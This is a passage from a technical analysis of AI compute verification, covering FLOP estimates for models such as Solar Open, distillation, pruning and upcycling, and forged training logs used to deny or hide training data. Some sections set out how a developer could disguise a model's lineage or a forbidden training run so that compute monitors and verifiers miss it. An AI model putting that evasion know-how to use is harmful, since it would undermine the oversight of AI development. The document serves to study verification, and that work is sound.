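A single yearly rate may not exist. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from compute budgets, which grew about fourfold a year, rather than from a long list of innovations. Its extrapolations suggest that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two innovations whose savings depend on the scale of training: the move from an older network design to transformers, and a better balance between model size and data. An inspector who applies a rate measured on the largest models to a small one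 could therefore overstate the savings.

Individual developers also make sudden gains. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the designs of Solar Open 100B and its successor in small test models that differ only in architecture. To reach 55 per cent on MMLU, the old design needed 671 billion tokens and the new one 210 billion, a saving of a factor of 3.2. On HellaSwag, the old design needed 377 billion tokens to match the new one's score at 210 billion, a saving of a factor of only 1.8. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that beat its predecessor across the board with fewer training tokens, which its developers attribute partly to better data.

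Upstage compared Solar with GLM-4.5-Base, a 106-billion-parameter model trained on 23 trillion tokens, from the same family as the model that a critic accused Upstage of copying. Solar matched its English scores after about 10.9 trillion tokens and its Korean scores after 17.8 trillion. An inspector who compared the earlier checkpoint's English scores with GLM's would have estimated that Solar had been trained on 23 trillion tokens, more than twice the actual number at that point.

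Estimates based on typical models are therefore neither lower nor upper bounds on training compute. A lower bound has to assume the most efficient method available. Because training efficiency is improving quickly and at an uncertain rate, that bound may be far below the compute Upstage used.

### The total under other histories

Even if every declared figure is correct, the total depends on what other computation took place and how much of it the inspector counts. After pre-training, Upstage trained Solar on another 1.15 trillion tokens, a stage it calls mid-training. It had also used its own Solar Pro 2 and several open models to generate 4.5 trillion of the pre-training tokens. For each of these teacher models, the extra compute is 2 × (teacher's active parameters) × (tokens generated). The factor is two instead of six because generating tokens involves running the teacher but not training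 it.

| History | Added compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared pre-training only | – | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| With mid-training | 0.08 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| With mid-training and synthetic text from a teacher with 12 billion active parameters | 0.19 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| With mid-training and synthetic text from a teacher with 100 billion active parameters | 0.98 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
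| With mid-training and discarded work equal to all the training above it | 1.58 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

The teacher sizes in the table are examples, since an inspector would have to guess the mix Upstage used. With a teacher of about 158 billion active parameters, generating the text would take as much compute as pre-training on the full dataset. The calculation also covers only the tokens Upstage kept. If Upstage threw away two generated documents for each one it used, the compute for generation would triple.

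Discarded training is harder to estimate, and the available records differ widely. The largest K2-Horizon model was returned to an earlier checkpoint 40 times during pre-training, usually because the loss had suddenly jumped. If each rollback had been as deep as the deepest in its phase, the repeated steps would have added 36 per cent to the run, but the real figure is presumably much lower. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), on an image-generation system, reports 1.1 million chip-hours for the whole project, including failed runs and side experiments, and 0.72 million for the experiments in the main paper. With a similar ratio, Solar's total would be 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

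Other developers leave this work out. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives chip-hours for each stage of the released model but excludes tests, discarded runs and retries. Denain and Wu found that companies use most of their research compute before the final run, so the last row of the table may be too low for some developers.

If the declarations are true, the first two rows are each a lower bound on the project's compute. The teacher rows are lower bounds only if the teachers were at least as large as assumed. The last row is a scenario rather than a bound, and no row in the table gives an upper bound.

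### Chip-hours as an upper bound

For an upper bound, the inspector needs to know the hardware. Solar's 480 chips could provide about 1.04 million chip-hours in 90 days. NVIDIA's *DGX B200* specification lists 72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers for a machine with eight of these chips. That figure assumes a shortcut for matrices in which half the entries are zero. Without the shortcut, the peak per chip is 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ with 16-bit numbers.

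In that time, the cluster could have performed at most 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations at the 16-bit speed, which is below the European threshold, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ at the 8-bit speed, which is above it. The released weights are 16-bit numbers, but Upstage says it trained with a mixture of both formats, so a cautious inspector has to use the higher figure. Upstage's declared speed of 7,200 tokens per second per chip gives a tighter limit of 27 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. These limits all assume that the three-month plan held and that Upstage used no other chips.

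Upstage has published a total for chip time for Solar's successor. The model card, Upstage's *Solar Open 2*, lists 15 billion active parameters, about 12 trillion tokens and 2 million hours on B200 chips. An inspector can compare two calculations:

6ND: 6 × (15 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) = 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Chip-hours: (2 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (2.25 × 10¹⁵) = 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second result is 15 times the first, or 30 times at the 8-bit speed. Real runs never reach the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so the gap does not mean that Upstage is hiding something. Beam's developers measured 21 per cent of the same 16-bit peak on a related Nvidia chip during steady pre-training, and 18 per cent once they included slow periods after restarts. Solar Open 100B's declared speed works out at 23 per cent. Published peaks can be unreachable even in simple tests.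 *LLMQ* (2025) describes one Nvidia chip that reached only three-quarters of its advertised speed on a single large matrix multiplication, though two other chips slightly exceeded theirs.

Low utilisation explains only part of the gap. At the earlier model's speed of useful arithmetic, Solar Open 2's pre-training would take about 0.58 million chip-hours, leaving 1.4 million unexplained. The card does not break the hours down, but post-training could account for much of the rest. Upstage trained twelve specialist versions of the full 250-billion-parameter model, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning the model generates long attempts at tasks, and the 6ND estimate for pre-training includes none of this compute. The estimate also omits part of the compute used for attention, which grows with the length of the text,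 and Upstage extended the model to a million tokens of context. The total may also include test models, failed runs and idle time.

The same 1.4 million hours could also contain an undeclared run two and a half times as large as the declared one, and nothing in the weights or the model card rules this out. For Solar Open 2, the 6ND figure is a lower bound on the training compute if the token count is true. The chip-hours at the 8-bit peak give an upper bound of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the hours are complete. An inspector could narrow the range with a log of what each chip was doing.

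This upper bound covers only Solar Open 2's own training, but Upstage copied 2.3 per cent of the model's starting weights from Solar Open 100B. Counting the earlier model's pre-training more than doubles the 6ND total, from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The only measured benefit of copying the weights was small. In a test with a slightly smaller model, they cut the tokens needed to reach an early loss target from 21.5 to 12.6 billion. That difference is less than 0.1 per cent of the 12 trillion tokens planned for Solar Open 2, but the advantage was still growing at that point, so the final benefit may have been larger.

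## Distilled and upcycled models, and the cost of disguising a history

Upstage measured only a small saving from copying old weights into Solar Open 2. Other developers have saved far more by building on finished models, so an inspector has to set the lower bound on marginal compute very low. Whether such developers could hide the models they built on depends partly on how much compute retraining takes.

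### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before answering, together with six smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company generated about 800,000 samples with R1, averaging 5,355 tokens each, and trained existing Qwen and Llama models on them for two or three passes. The samples contain 4.3 billion tokens in total. R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so for the 32-billion-parameter student the compute was roughly

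Training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (8.6 to 12.9 × 10⁹) = 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Generating the samples: 2 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) = 3.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, this student scored 72.6 per cent and R1 scored 79.8 per cent. DeepSeek also trained the same starting model with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps of 512 answers each. That model scored only 47.0 per cent, although it produced at least 5 million answers during training, six times as many as the distillation set contained.

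Both models began as Qwen2.5-32B, so neither is a baseline trained from scratch. The student's marginal compute of 2.0 to 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP excludes the pre-training of Qwen2.5-32B and of R1's base model. It also excludes the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek used for R1, its precursor R1-Zero and their training data.

Wani and colleagues describe the student's training as a relatively small part of the compute used in distillation. This is true of the smallest R1 student, which has 1.5 billion parameters and took about a third as much compute to train as the samples took to generate. But training the 32-billion-parameter student took at least five times as much compute as generation. The gains from distillation can also be narrow. The smallest student scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, against 9.3 for OpenAI's much more expensive GPT-4o, but 33.8 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against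 GPT-4o's 49.9.

### Reasoning distillation at equal compute

Training small models on reasoning text makes them much better, but the text is long, so training on it takes more compute. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gain is worth the extra compute in *Scale or Reason?*. They had one teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same prompts twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other and compared them on 18 benchmarks.

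At equal model size, the students trained on reasoning did better in 28 of 40 comparisons. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning outperformed a 14-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers. But the reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times as long, and at equal training compute a larger student trained on plain answers usually did at least as well. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on plain answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning while using a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning text was worth the extra compute only on open-ended tasks and for students of 7 billion parameters or more. Even there, a mix with 25 to 50 per cent reasoning data gave most of the benefit.

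An inspector therefore can't assume that the smaller of two equally capable students took less marginal compute. The study counts only the compute used to train the students. Its teacher uses 22 billion parameters per token, so generating a token takes 44 billion operations, while training a 3-billion-parameter student on that token takes 18 billion. Including the teacher's compute would put the small reasoning student's total even further above that of the larger plain student.

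### Pruned models

Pruning removes parts of a trained network. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia made its Minitron models this way. The team ran 1,024 text samples through Nemotron-4 15B, a model trained on 8 trillion tokens, to find the units that mattered least. They removed those units and trained the remaining 8.3 billion parameters on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original model.

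The result scored 63.8 on MMLU, against 66.6 for the parent. Nemotron-3 8B, an older Nvidia model trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7. Minitron needed 40 times fewer tokens than this baseline, but the saving in compute is smaller because the teacher also has to process every token:

Minitron 8B: 6 × (8.3 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) + 2 × (15.6 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) = 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

Nemotron-3 8B: 6 × (8.5 × 10⁹) × (3.8 × 10¹²) = 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP

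Minitron took 25 times less marginal compute but four times more lineage compute, which includes the 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP used to train its parent. For the whole family of 15-, 8- and 4-billion-parameter models, Nvidia reports a compute saving of only 1.8 times, because the largest still has to be trained from scratch.

Nvidia repeated the method on other companies' models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes cutting Mistral NeMo down to 8 billion parameters and retraining it on 380 billion tokens. The paper reports that the smaller model beat every similarly sized model it was compared with, including some trained on many trillions of tokens.

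These baselines differ from the pruned models in data and age as well as in starting weights. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed those differences. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, cut it roughly in half by several methods, and retrained each result on another 50 billion. They also trained networks of the same shape from random weights. With one method, which narrows every layer, the pruned model averaged 66.3 per cent accuracy over eight tests. A from-scratch model averaged 59.9 per cent when trained on the same 50 billion tokens and 67.5 per cent when trained on all 250 billion.

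Inheriting the parent's weights therefore helped less than a fivefold increase in training data. The saving was far smaller than Nvidia's, perhaps because this parent was trained on only 200 billion tokens, not 8 trillion. Methods that delete individual weights instead of whole units mostly kept a small lead over the 250-billion-token models. However, Xu and colleagues matched tokens, not compute. By the 6ND rule, the from-scratch model of 4.5 billion parameters used only about 60 per cent of the pipeline's total compute, so matching compute would favour training from scratch more. The benefit of pruning also shrank as the researchers removed more of the parent, and almost vanished at 81 per cent.

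### Upcycled models

Komatsuzaki and colleagues introduced the usual form of upcycling in 2022. A developer copies the feed-forward blocks of a dense model several times to make the experts of a sparse model, then continues training. Critics have alleged that Huawei built its Pangu Pro MoE this way from a Qwen model.

An upcycled model can work as soon as the copies are made. *Rosetta* (2026) describes one in which the developers scaled the weights so that the experts' combined output equals that of the original block. Before any further training, the model scored 52.40 on MMLU, against 52.81 for its parent, Qwen3-0.6B. Making it had taken almost no compute beyond what was used to train the parent.

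Researchers disagree about how long the head start from upcycling lasts. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, illustrate the 2022 result with a dense model trained on 2 trillion tokens and then upcycled with 0.4 trillion more. A sparse model trained from scratch would need 2.4 trillion tokens to match it, six times the 0.4 trillion used for upcycling. But *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) recounts a 2024 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues in which the advantage disappeared much sooner. They upcycled a 1-billion-parameter model that had also been trained on 2 trillion tokens. The same sparse design trained from scratch caught up after about 500 billion tokens and surpassed it near 600 billion.

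Liew and colleagues fitted a formula that helps to explain the difference. If the dense model trains on D₁ tokens and the upcycled model on D₂ more, the loss is

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where A, E and the three α values are positive constants. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start, but through α₃ it also slows further progress. The likely reason is that the experts begin as identical copies of a well-trained block and have trouble specialising. The team concluded that upcycling pays only when a dense model already exists and the further training is short. They tested sparse models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

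Developers still use upcycling for long runs. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) started from Qwen3-0.6B and trained a model with 17.3 billion parameters, 0.86 billion of them active, on 5.1 trillion tokens. After post-training, which included further distillation, it beat models with several times as many active parameters. By the 6ND rule, the added pre-training took 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used to train the parent on 36 trillion tokens. The team's only comparison with training from scratch covered 100 billion tokens, over which the upcycled model learned faster.

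### Marginal and lineage compute side by side

In *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026), Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues distilled the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model into three smaller ones, called Apertus-v1.1. They used 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the original. They ran the original model once over the whole dataset and stored its 256 highest probabilities for each token, which took 1.5 petabytes of disk space. The smaller models learned mainly to reproduce those probabilities.

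The table compares the students with four small models from other developers. Panferov and colleagues appear to count a multiplication and an addition as one operation, so the table doubles their compute figures to match the 6ND rule. The score is an average over six benchmarks, and compute is in 10²² FLOP.

| Model | Score | Marginal compute | Lineage compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-v1.1 4B (distilled) | 61.5 | 6.8 | 80.8 |
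| SmolLM3 3B | 60.9 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 58.0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Apertus-v1.1 1.5B (distilled) | 56.7 | 4.4 | 78.4 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 54.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.2 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Apertus-v1.1 0.5B (distilled) | 51.8 | 3.2 | 77.2 |

The distilled models rank fourth, fifth and last of the seven by marginal compute, but first, second and third by lineage compute. A rule with a limit of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would cover none of the seven models if it counted marginal compute, and only the three distilled ones if it counted lineage compute.

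In the marginal column, each student's figure includes all the compute used to generate the teacher's output, 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, although all three students trained on the same output. Splitting that compute equally would lower each distilled model's figure by 1.9 × 10²² FLOP. The other four models may also have learned from text that older models generated, which would raise their lineage compute.

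Neither count predicts the scores well. The smallest student has the third-highest lineage compute and the lowest score, so lineage compute can greatly overstate what a small model can do. Marginal compute can understate what a model can do. The largest student beat SmolLM3 with about a third of the marginal compute, so an inspector who assumed ordinary training would have greatly overestimated the student's compute.

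The term "from scratch" is also ambiguous for the students, because they learn from the teacher's predictions but don't inherit its weights. If they began with random weights, as is usual in this kind of training, their developers could truthfully say they trained the models from scratch.

Distillation does not always save compute. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which rises with the student's size. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training does at least as well. A developer that needs only one student and would have to train the teacher first is better off with ordinary training. A better teacher can even produce a worse student if the gap in ability between them is too large. Large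 savings therefore depend on a teacher that someone else has already trained or that has other uses.

### What a disguise would cost

Those who trust forensic inference reply that a liar has to pay for a disguise. Suppose the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP and someone trains a substitute that has a different history, for a fraction r of that amount. If the substitute learns from the original by distillation, r follows from the costs above:

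r = (6N_sD_s + 2N_tD_s) / 6N_tD_t = (D_s / D_t) × (N_s / N_t + 1/3)

Here N_s and N_t are the parameter counts of the student and teacher, and D_s and D_t are the numbers of tokens each was trained on. The formula gives 1.0 per cent for Minitron 8B and 9 per cent for the largest Apertus student. Using a smaller student can reduce the compute only to a limited extent, because the teacher still has to process every token.

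The upcycling experiment of Muennighoff and colleagues is the closest case to r near 50 per cent. A sparse model of that layout needs about 1.75 times as much arithmetic per token as its dense parent, according to the parameter formulas of Liew and colleagues. By that measure, the model trained from scratch caught up with the upcycled model and pulled ahead when the further training had used 44 to 53 per cent of the parent's compute.

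The table assumes chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations per second but run at a quarter of that speed, close to the utilisation that Beam and Solar achieved.

| r | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 chips | Reported quality at a similar r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10²³ | 5 days | Minitron 8B: 63.8 on MMLU, parent 66.6 |
| 10% | 10²⁴ | 46 days | Apertus-v1.1 4B: average of 61.5, parent 65.0 |
| 50% | 5 × 10²⁴ | 231 days | Upcycled model: no better than one trained from scratch |

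The losses of about three points include the effect of halving the model's size. They also come from parent models trained with about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, and nobody knows whether the same fractions would be enough at 10²⁵ FLOP.

Whether monitors would notice the retraining depends on the smallest job they track. Barnett estimated 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training a leading model. *UniComp* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's retraining of a pruned 4-billion-parameter model took 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 chips. The 1 per cent job in the table would take 18 days on that many chips, so monitoring designed to find only the largest clusters would miss it.

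Compute accounting, which checks declared work against everything the chips could have done, is stricter but needs precise records. A gap as large as the unexplained chip-hours on Solar Open 2's model card would be enough to run the 10 per cent job twice, but not enough to run the 50 per cent job.

The cost also has to be compared with what the liar gains. A company that passes off a published model as its own pays a fraction r of the full training cost, so at r = 1 per cent it saves 99 per cent. Cost deters the company only as r approaches 100 per cent. Chip records may be a greater danger, because they would expose a claimed from-scratch run of 10²⁵ FLOP if the company's chips did only 10²³ FLOP in that period. A Prover hiding a forbidden run has already spent 10²⁵ FLOP in secret, and the substitute adds between 1 and 50 per cent to that. Monitors who missed the original run are unlikely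 to catch a much smaller one, and the added expense would not deter the kind of state Shavit fears, one willing to pay double.

The argument that disguising a model's history takes too much compute is therefore weakest for small students. The R1 student with 32 billion parameters took less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP of marginal compute, or under 0.03 per cent of 10²⁵, and anyone with a few dozen chips could repeat that training in days or weeks. The compute requirement alone would stop almost nobody, though retraining may leave traces of the parent in the weights.

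It is stronger for large models whose makers have little spare compute. Training a substitute as large as its teacher takes a third more compute per token than ordinary training, because the teacher has to run alongside it. If the original took 10²⁶ FLOP, even r = 10 per cent means another 10²⁵ FLOP, or 46 days on 10,000 chips. A developer whose chips are already busy would have to delay other work to free them, and a Verifier with reliable chip records would have a good chance of noticing. The low values of r here all come from students smaller than their teachers, so matching a leading model at full size might also need a much larger r.

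## One set of weights, two possible training datasets

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that a developer could hide which data it trained on without retraining the model, by giving a false account of the data behind the finished weights. A training step depends on the data only through the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, so two batches of data with the same gradient move the weights in the same way. If the developer found a substitute with the same gradient for every batch containing a forbidden record, it could present a training history that omits the record and ends in exactly the weights the model has.

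Forging a history this way is easier than finding a second genuine run that happens to end in the same weights, because the forger reuses the real run's checkpoints and each substitute batch has to reproduce only one step.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y = wx. For a training example (x, y), let the loss be (wx − y)²/2. The gradient is then

(wx − y) × x

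Training starts at w = 0. The example (1, 2) gives a gradient of (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, and the example (2, 1) gives (0 − 1) × 2 = −2. With a step size of 0.1, either example moves w to 0.2, so nobody can tell from the new weight which one the developer used.

The match lasts for only one step. At w = 0.2, the gradient is −1.8 for (1, 2) but −1.2 for (2, 1). A developer that trains on (1, 2) again reaches w = 0.38, while (2, 1) would have led to 0.32. To keep up the false account, the developer has to find new matching data at every step:

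| Step | Weight before the step | True example | Gradient | Example in the false account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 2) | −2 | (2, 1) |
| 2 | 0.2 | (1, 2) | −1.8 | (2, 1.3) |
| 3 | 0.38 | (1, 2) | −1.62 | (2, 1.57) |

The real run used one example three times, but the false account needs three different examples. An auditor who knew the dataset contained only one example would reject the false account.

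### Forgeability

Thudi and colleagues define forging in terms of a training log, which lists the weights before each step and the batch used in it. Let g(w, x) be the weights that the training rule produces from weights w and batch x. A log is valid with tolerance ε if, at every step i,

distance between wᵢ₊₁ and g(wᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ ε

In an approach called proof-of-learning, a verifier repeats training steps to test a claim about how a model was trained. The verifier allows small differences in the results because rounding can keep even a truthfully reported step from repeating exactly.

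A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if someone could replace the batches in any exact log based on D with batches from D′, without changing any recorded weights, and still have a valid log. The two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other. The definition assumes the same initial weights and training settings throughout.

Let R(D) be the set of all models that training on D can reach from the given starting point. Thudi and colleagues prove that if D and D′ are forgeable with ε = 0, then

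R(D) = R(D′)

The proof is that forging leaves the recorded weights unchanged, so any weights reachable with D are also reachable with D′, and the same argument works in reverse. A converse also holds: two datasets that can produce the same sequences of weights are exactly forgeable.

In the one-weight example, the datasets {(1, 2)} and {(2, 1)} are not forgeable, because training on them diverges at the second step. But {(1, 2)} and {(−1, −2)} are exactly forgeable, since both give the gradient w − 2 at every value of w. Even with a copy of every checkpoint, an inspector could not tell from the weights which of the last two datasets the developer used.

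### Forging with no data in common

Large batches make approximate forging easier. If a developer draws two large batches at random from the same source, their average gradients will be close, even if the batches share no examples. Thudi and colleagues use this fact to prove that forging is possible with entirely separate data. Their theorem assumes that the developer can choose the batch size and can draw new examples without limit from a source in which every example has zero probability. Then, for any tolerance ε above zero, almost any dataset D is contained in a larger finite dataset that can be forged to within ε using another finite dataset that shares no examples with it.

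*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) restates this theorem and describes the two training trajectories as identical. The recorded weights are identical because forging does not change them, but a verifier who repeats a step with the substitute data may get weights that differ from the recorded ones by up to ε.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. It applies to an enlarged dataset rather than the developer's original one. It also assumes that every example has zero probability. That makes sense for continuous data, but digital images and text can take only finitely many values.

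The batches may also have to be very large. Let σ measure how much the updates from single examples vary. For a log of 1,000 steps, the bound behind the theorem guarantees a 50 per cent chance of forging to within 2 per cent of σ only if each batch has about 14 million examples. The bound is crude, so a forger might need far fewer. Thudi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that forgeable datasets exist but not what they look like.

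### Unlearning as a claim about history

The theorem was aimed at machine unlearning, which is making a trained model forget particular records. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, and a model may have memorised some of it. In exact unlearning, the developer retrains the model without the records. This is expensive, so developers also use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to be close to those of a retrained model.

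Thudi and colleagues object to testing unlearning by closeness of weights. If a developer could have reached its current weights without training on a record, the model would already count as having forgotten that record before anyone changed it, and the same weights would count as both trained and not trained on it. They conclude that unlearning has to be defined by procedure, that a developer can at most show it ran a particular algorithm, and that an outsider has to be able to check that it did.

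Even proof that the developer ran every computation as described would not be enough, because the developer could have run them all correctly on substitute data. Thudi and colleagues therefore suggest that verifiers may also need to control where the data comes from.

Alkhatib and colleagues would define unlearning by a model's outputs instead. A developer might certify, for example, that its system reveals a person's private information at most 1 per cent of the time. They argue that retraining does not guarantee good behaviour, and show recognisable pictures of the cartoon character SpongeBob generated by an image model trained only on openly licensed images, none of which showed SpongeBob.

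They also discuss the objection that data protection law mainly concerns how developers use data, so a guarantee about outputs may not satisfy the law. They reply that unlearning has purposes beyond legal compliance and that separate work should deal with the origin of the data. But the objection is decisive for an inspector who wants to know a model's history. The SpongeBob pictures also show that a model's output can resemble a protected work even if the developer never trained on that work.

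### Denying that a record was used

A membership inference test uses a model's responses to guess whether a particular record was in its training data. An unusually low error on the record is one possible sign that it was. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) argue that a developer could answer a positive result with a forged training log that leaves the record out. They call such a log a proof of repudiation.

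They tried it on small image classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Following a forged log produces a slightly different model, so they checked whether up to five membership tests gave the same verdicts on both models. By their count, they could produce valid repudiations for at least 98.8 per cent of the MNIST images and 87.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. They conclude that a positive test cannot prove in court that a developer used a record, because the developer can raise a reasonable doubt.

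Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt, but in civil disputes over copyright or privacy, courts in many countries ask which account is more probable. Showing that the model could have been trained on a different dataset may not be enough.

Kong and colleagues also identify cases in which repudiation fails. A developer would find it harder to deny having used an unusual record, because the rest of the data may contain no good substitute. A challenger who knows the size of the real dataset can also reject the forged log, because the forged dataset is always smaller. More importantly, matching membership test results are a weak standard of validity, and a verifier who repeats the training steps can look for much smaller discrepancies.

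### Forged steps and rounding errors

Thudi and colleagues replaced batches in the training log of LeNet5, a small network for recognising digits. When they repeated a training step with a substitute batch of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they could choose from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images.

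These errors look tiny, but their significance depends on how large the errors in honest repetitions are. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Honest repetitions produce errors because computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions on a chip often depends on which order tests fastest at the time, so it can change from one repetition to the next.

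Suliman and colleagues repeated training steps from four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million parameters. For LeNet with batches of 1,000, repeating a genuine step gave an error of around 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip and 10⁻⁷ between two different types. The errors in the forged steps that Thudi and colleagues reported were therefore about 10 to 100 times larger.

The gap was wider when Suliman and colleagues ran the existing forging methods themselves. When they replaced every example in a batch, the forged errors were at least 10,000 times as large as the largest honest errors in two common number formats. In bfloat16, a less precise format, they were still about 100 times as large.

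Forging worked best when only one example in a batch of 100 needed replacing and training used bfloat16. The errors then ranged from about the size of those that occur without forgery to about ten times larger. They were larger when the model still predicted the example badly, as it often does early in training. A forger has to replace every appearance of a record, so one bad match can show that the whole account is false.

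These results may not carry over to large language models. The only language model in the study had about 660,000 parameters. Large models usually train in low-precision formats, often train on a document only once or a few times, and use much bigger batches. Each K2-Horizon step used about 20 million tokens, so a 2,000-token document would be a ten-thousandth of a batch. These differences should make a single document easier to replace without detection.

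### Choosing a threshold

A verifier has to decide how large an error to accept. According to Suliman and colleagues, Baluta and colleagues argued in 2023 that it should accept none, because repeating a computation with the same hardware, software and random seeds should give exactly the same result. They also proved that the existing forging methods could not achieve zero error in the cases earlier researchers had studied.

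Suliman and colleagues confirmed that honest errors can disappear when a step is repeated on the same type of chip with a fixed order of operations. But between two different types of chip, the error rose to about 10⁻⁶. A verifier who demanded an exact match, or set a threshold of 10⁻⁸, would reject an honest developer that had used a different type of chip from the verifier's. Raising the threshold to 10⁻⁶ could let through forged steps as accurate as the best ones that Thudi and colleagues found.

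### Whether exact forging is possible

A forger could avoid the problem of thresholds by finding substitute data with exactly the same gradient, but for single examples this is often impossible. Suppose the one-weight model gains an offset b, so that it predicts wx + b. The gradient now has a second part, wx + b − y, which also has to match. At w = b = 0, this part is −2 for the example (1, 2) and −1 for (2, 1), so the two examples no longer have the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues similarly prove that no two different examples give the same gradient in fully connected networks that sort inputs into classes.

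Batches allow more freedom, because only the average has to match. At w = b = 0, the batch (1, 2) and (3, 1) has an average gradient of −2.5 for w and −1.5 for b. The batch (1, 1) and (2, 2) has exactly the same averages. For fully connected networks, Suliman and colleagues prove that infinitely many substitute batches exist whenever

d × b > d₁ × (d + b)

Here d is the number of inputs, b is now the number of examples in the batch, and d₁ is the number of units in the first hidden layer. The condition can hold only if d₁ is smaller than both d and b, so many networks will not meet it.

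The substitutes also have to be possible data. The proof allows any real numbers, but pixel values in an ordinary image are whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues constructed altered images that matched the gradient to about 10⁻⁷, but they know of no efficient way to find matches that are also valid images. They conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible, but this is unproven, so a better forging method could still appear. Text presents a similar obstacle because tokens are also discrete.

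### How rare matching data are

In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) ask how likely randomly chosen data is to match a given gradient. In the original one-weight example, a point (x, y) matches at w = 0 if xy = 2. Infinitely many points satisfy this equation, but they lie on a curve, which has no area. Dixit and colleagues prove that, for linear regression in general, the exact matches for any non-zero gradient likewise have zero volume.

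Approximate matches take up some space, but not much. If x and y are equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10, roughly 1 point in 2,600 gives a gradient within 0.01 of −2. For a broad class of models, Dixit and colleagues show that the volume of matching data is at most

C × ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data and r is the number of directions in which changing the data may barely affect the gradient. C is a constant that does not depend on ε. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and r is 2 for linear regression. With these values, halving the tolerance divides the bound by 2³⁹¹, or about 10¹¹⁸. Dixit and colleagues report the same kind of scaling for batches.

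This result and the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, in which forging becomes almost certain, can both be true because they take different limits. Thudi and colleagues fix the tolerance and let the batches grow until their averages are nearly equal, while Dixit and colleagues let the tolerance shrink. The rarity result is weaker for complex data because C grows quickly with d, so at a fixed tolerance the bound eventually becomes too large to rule anything out. The result also assumes that the data vary smoothly over a continuous space, which text does not.

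Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can construct matching points by solving the equations instead of relying on chance. They argue that such points would look unusual and that auditors could detect them with statistical tests. Forgeries made from real records may escape those tests. Kong and colleagues checked whether their forged logs used some training images much more often than others and found the usage even enough.

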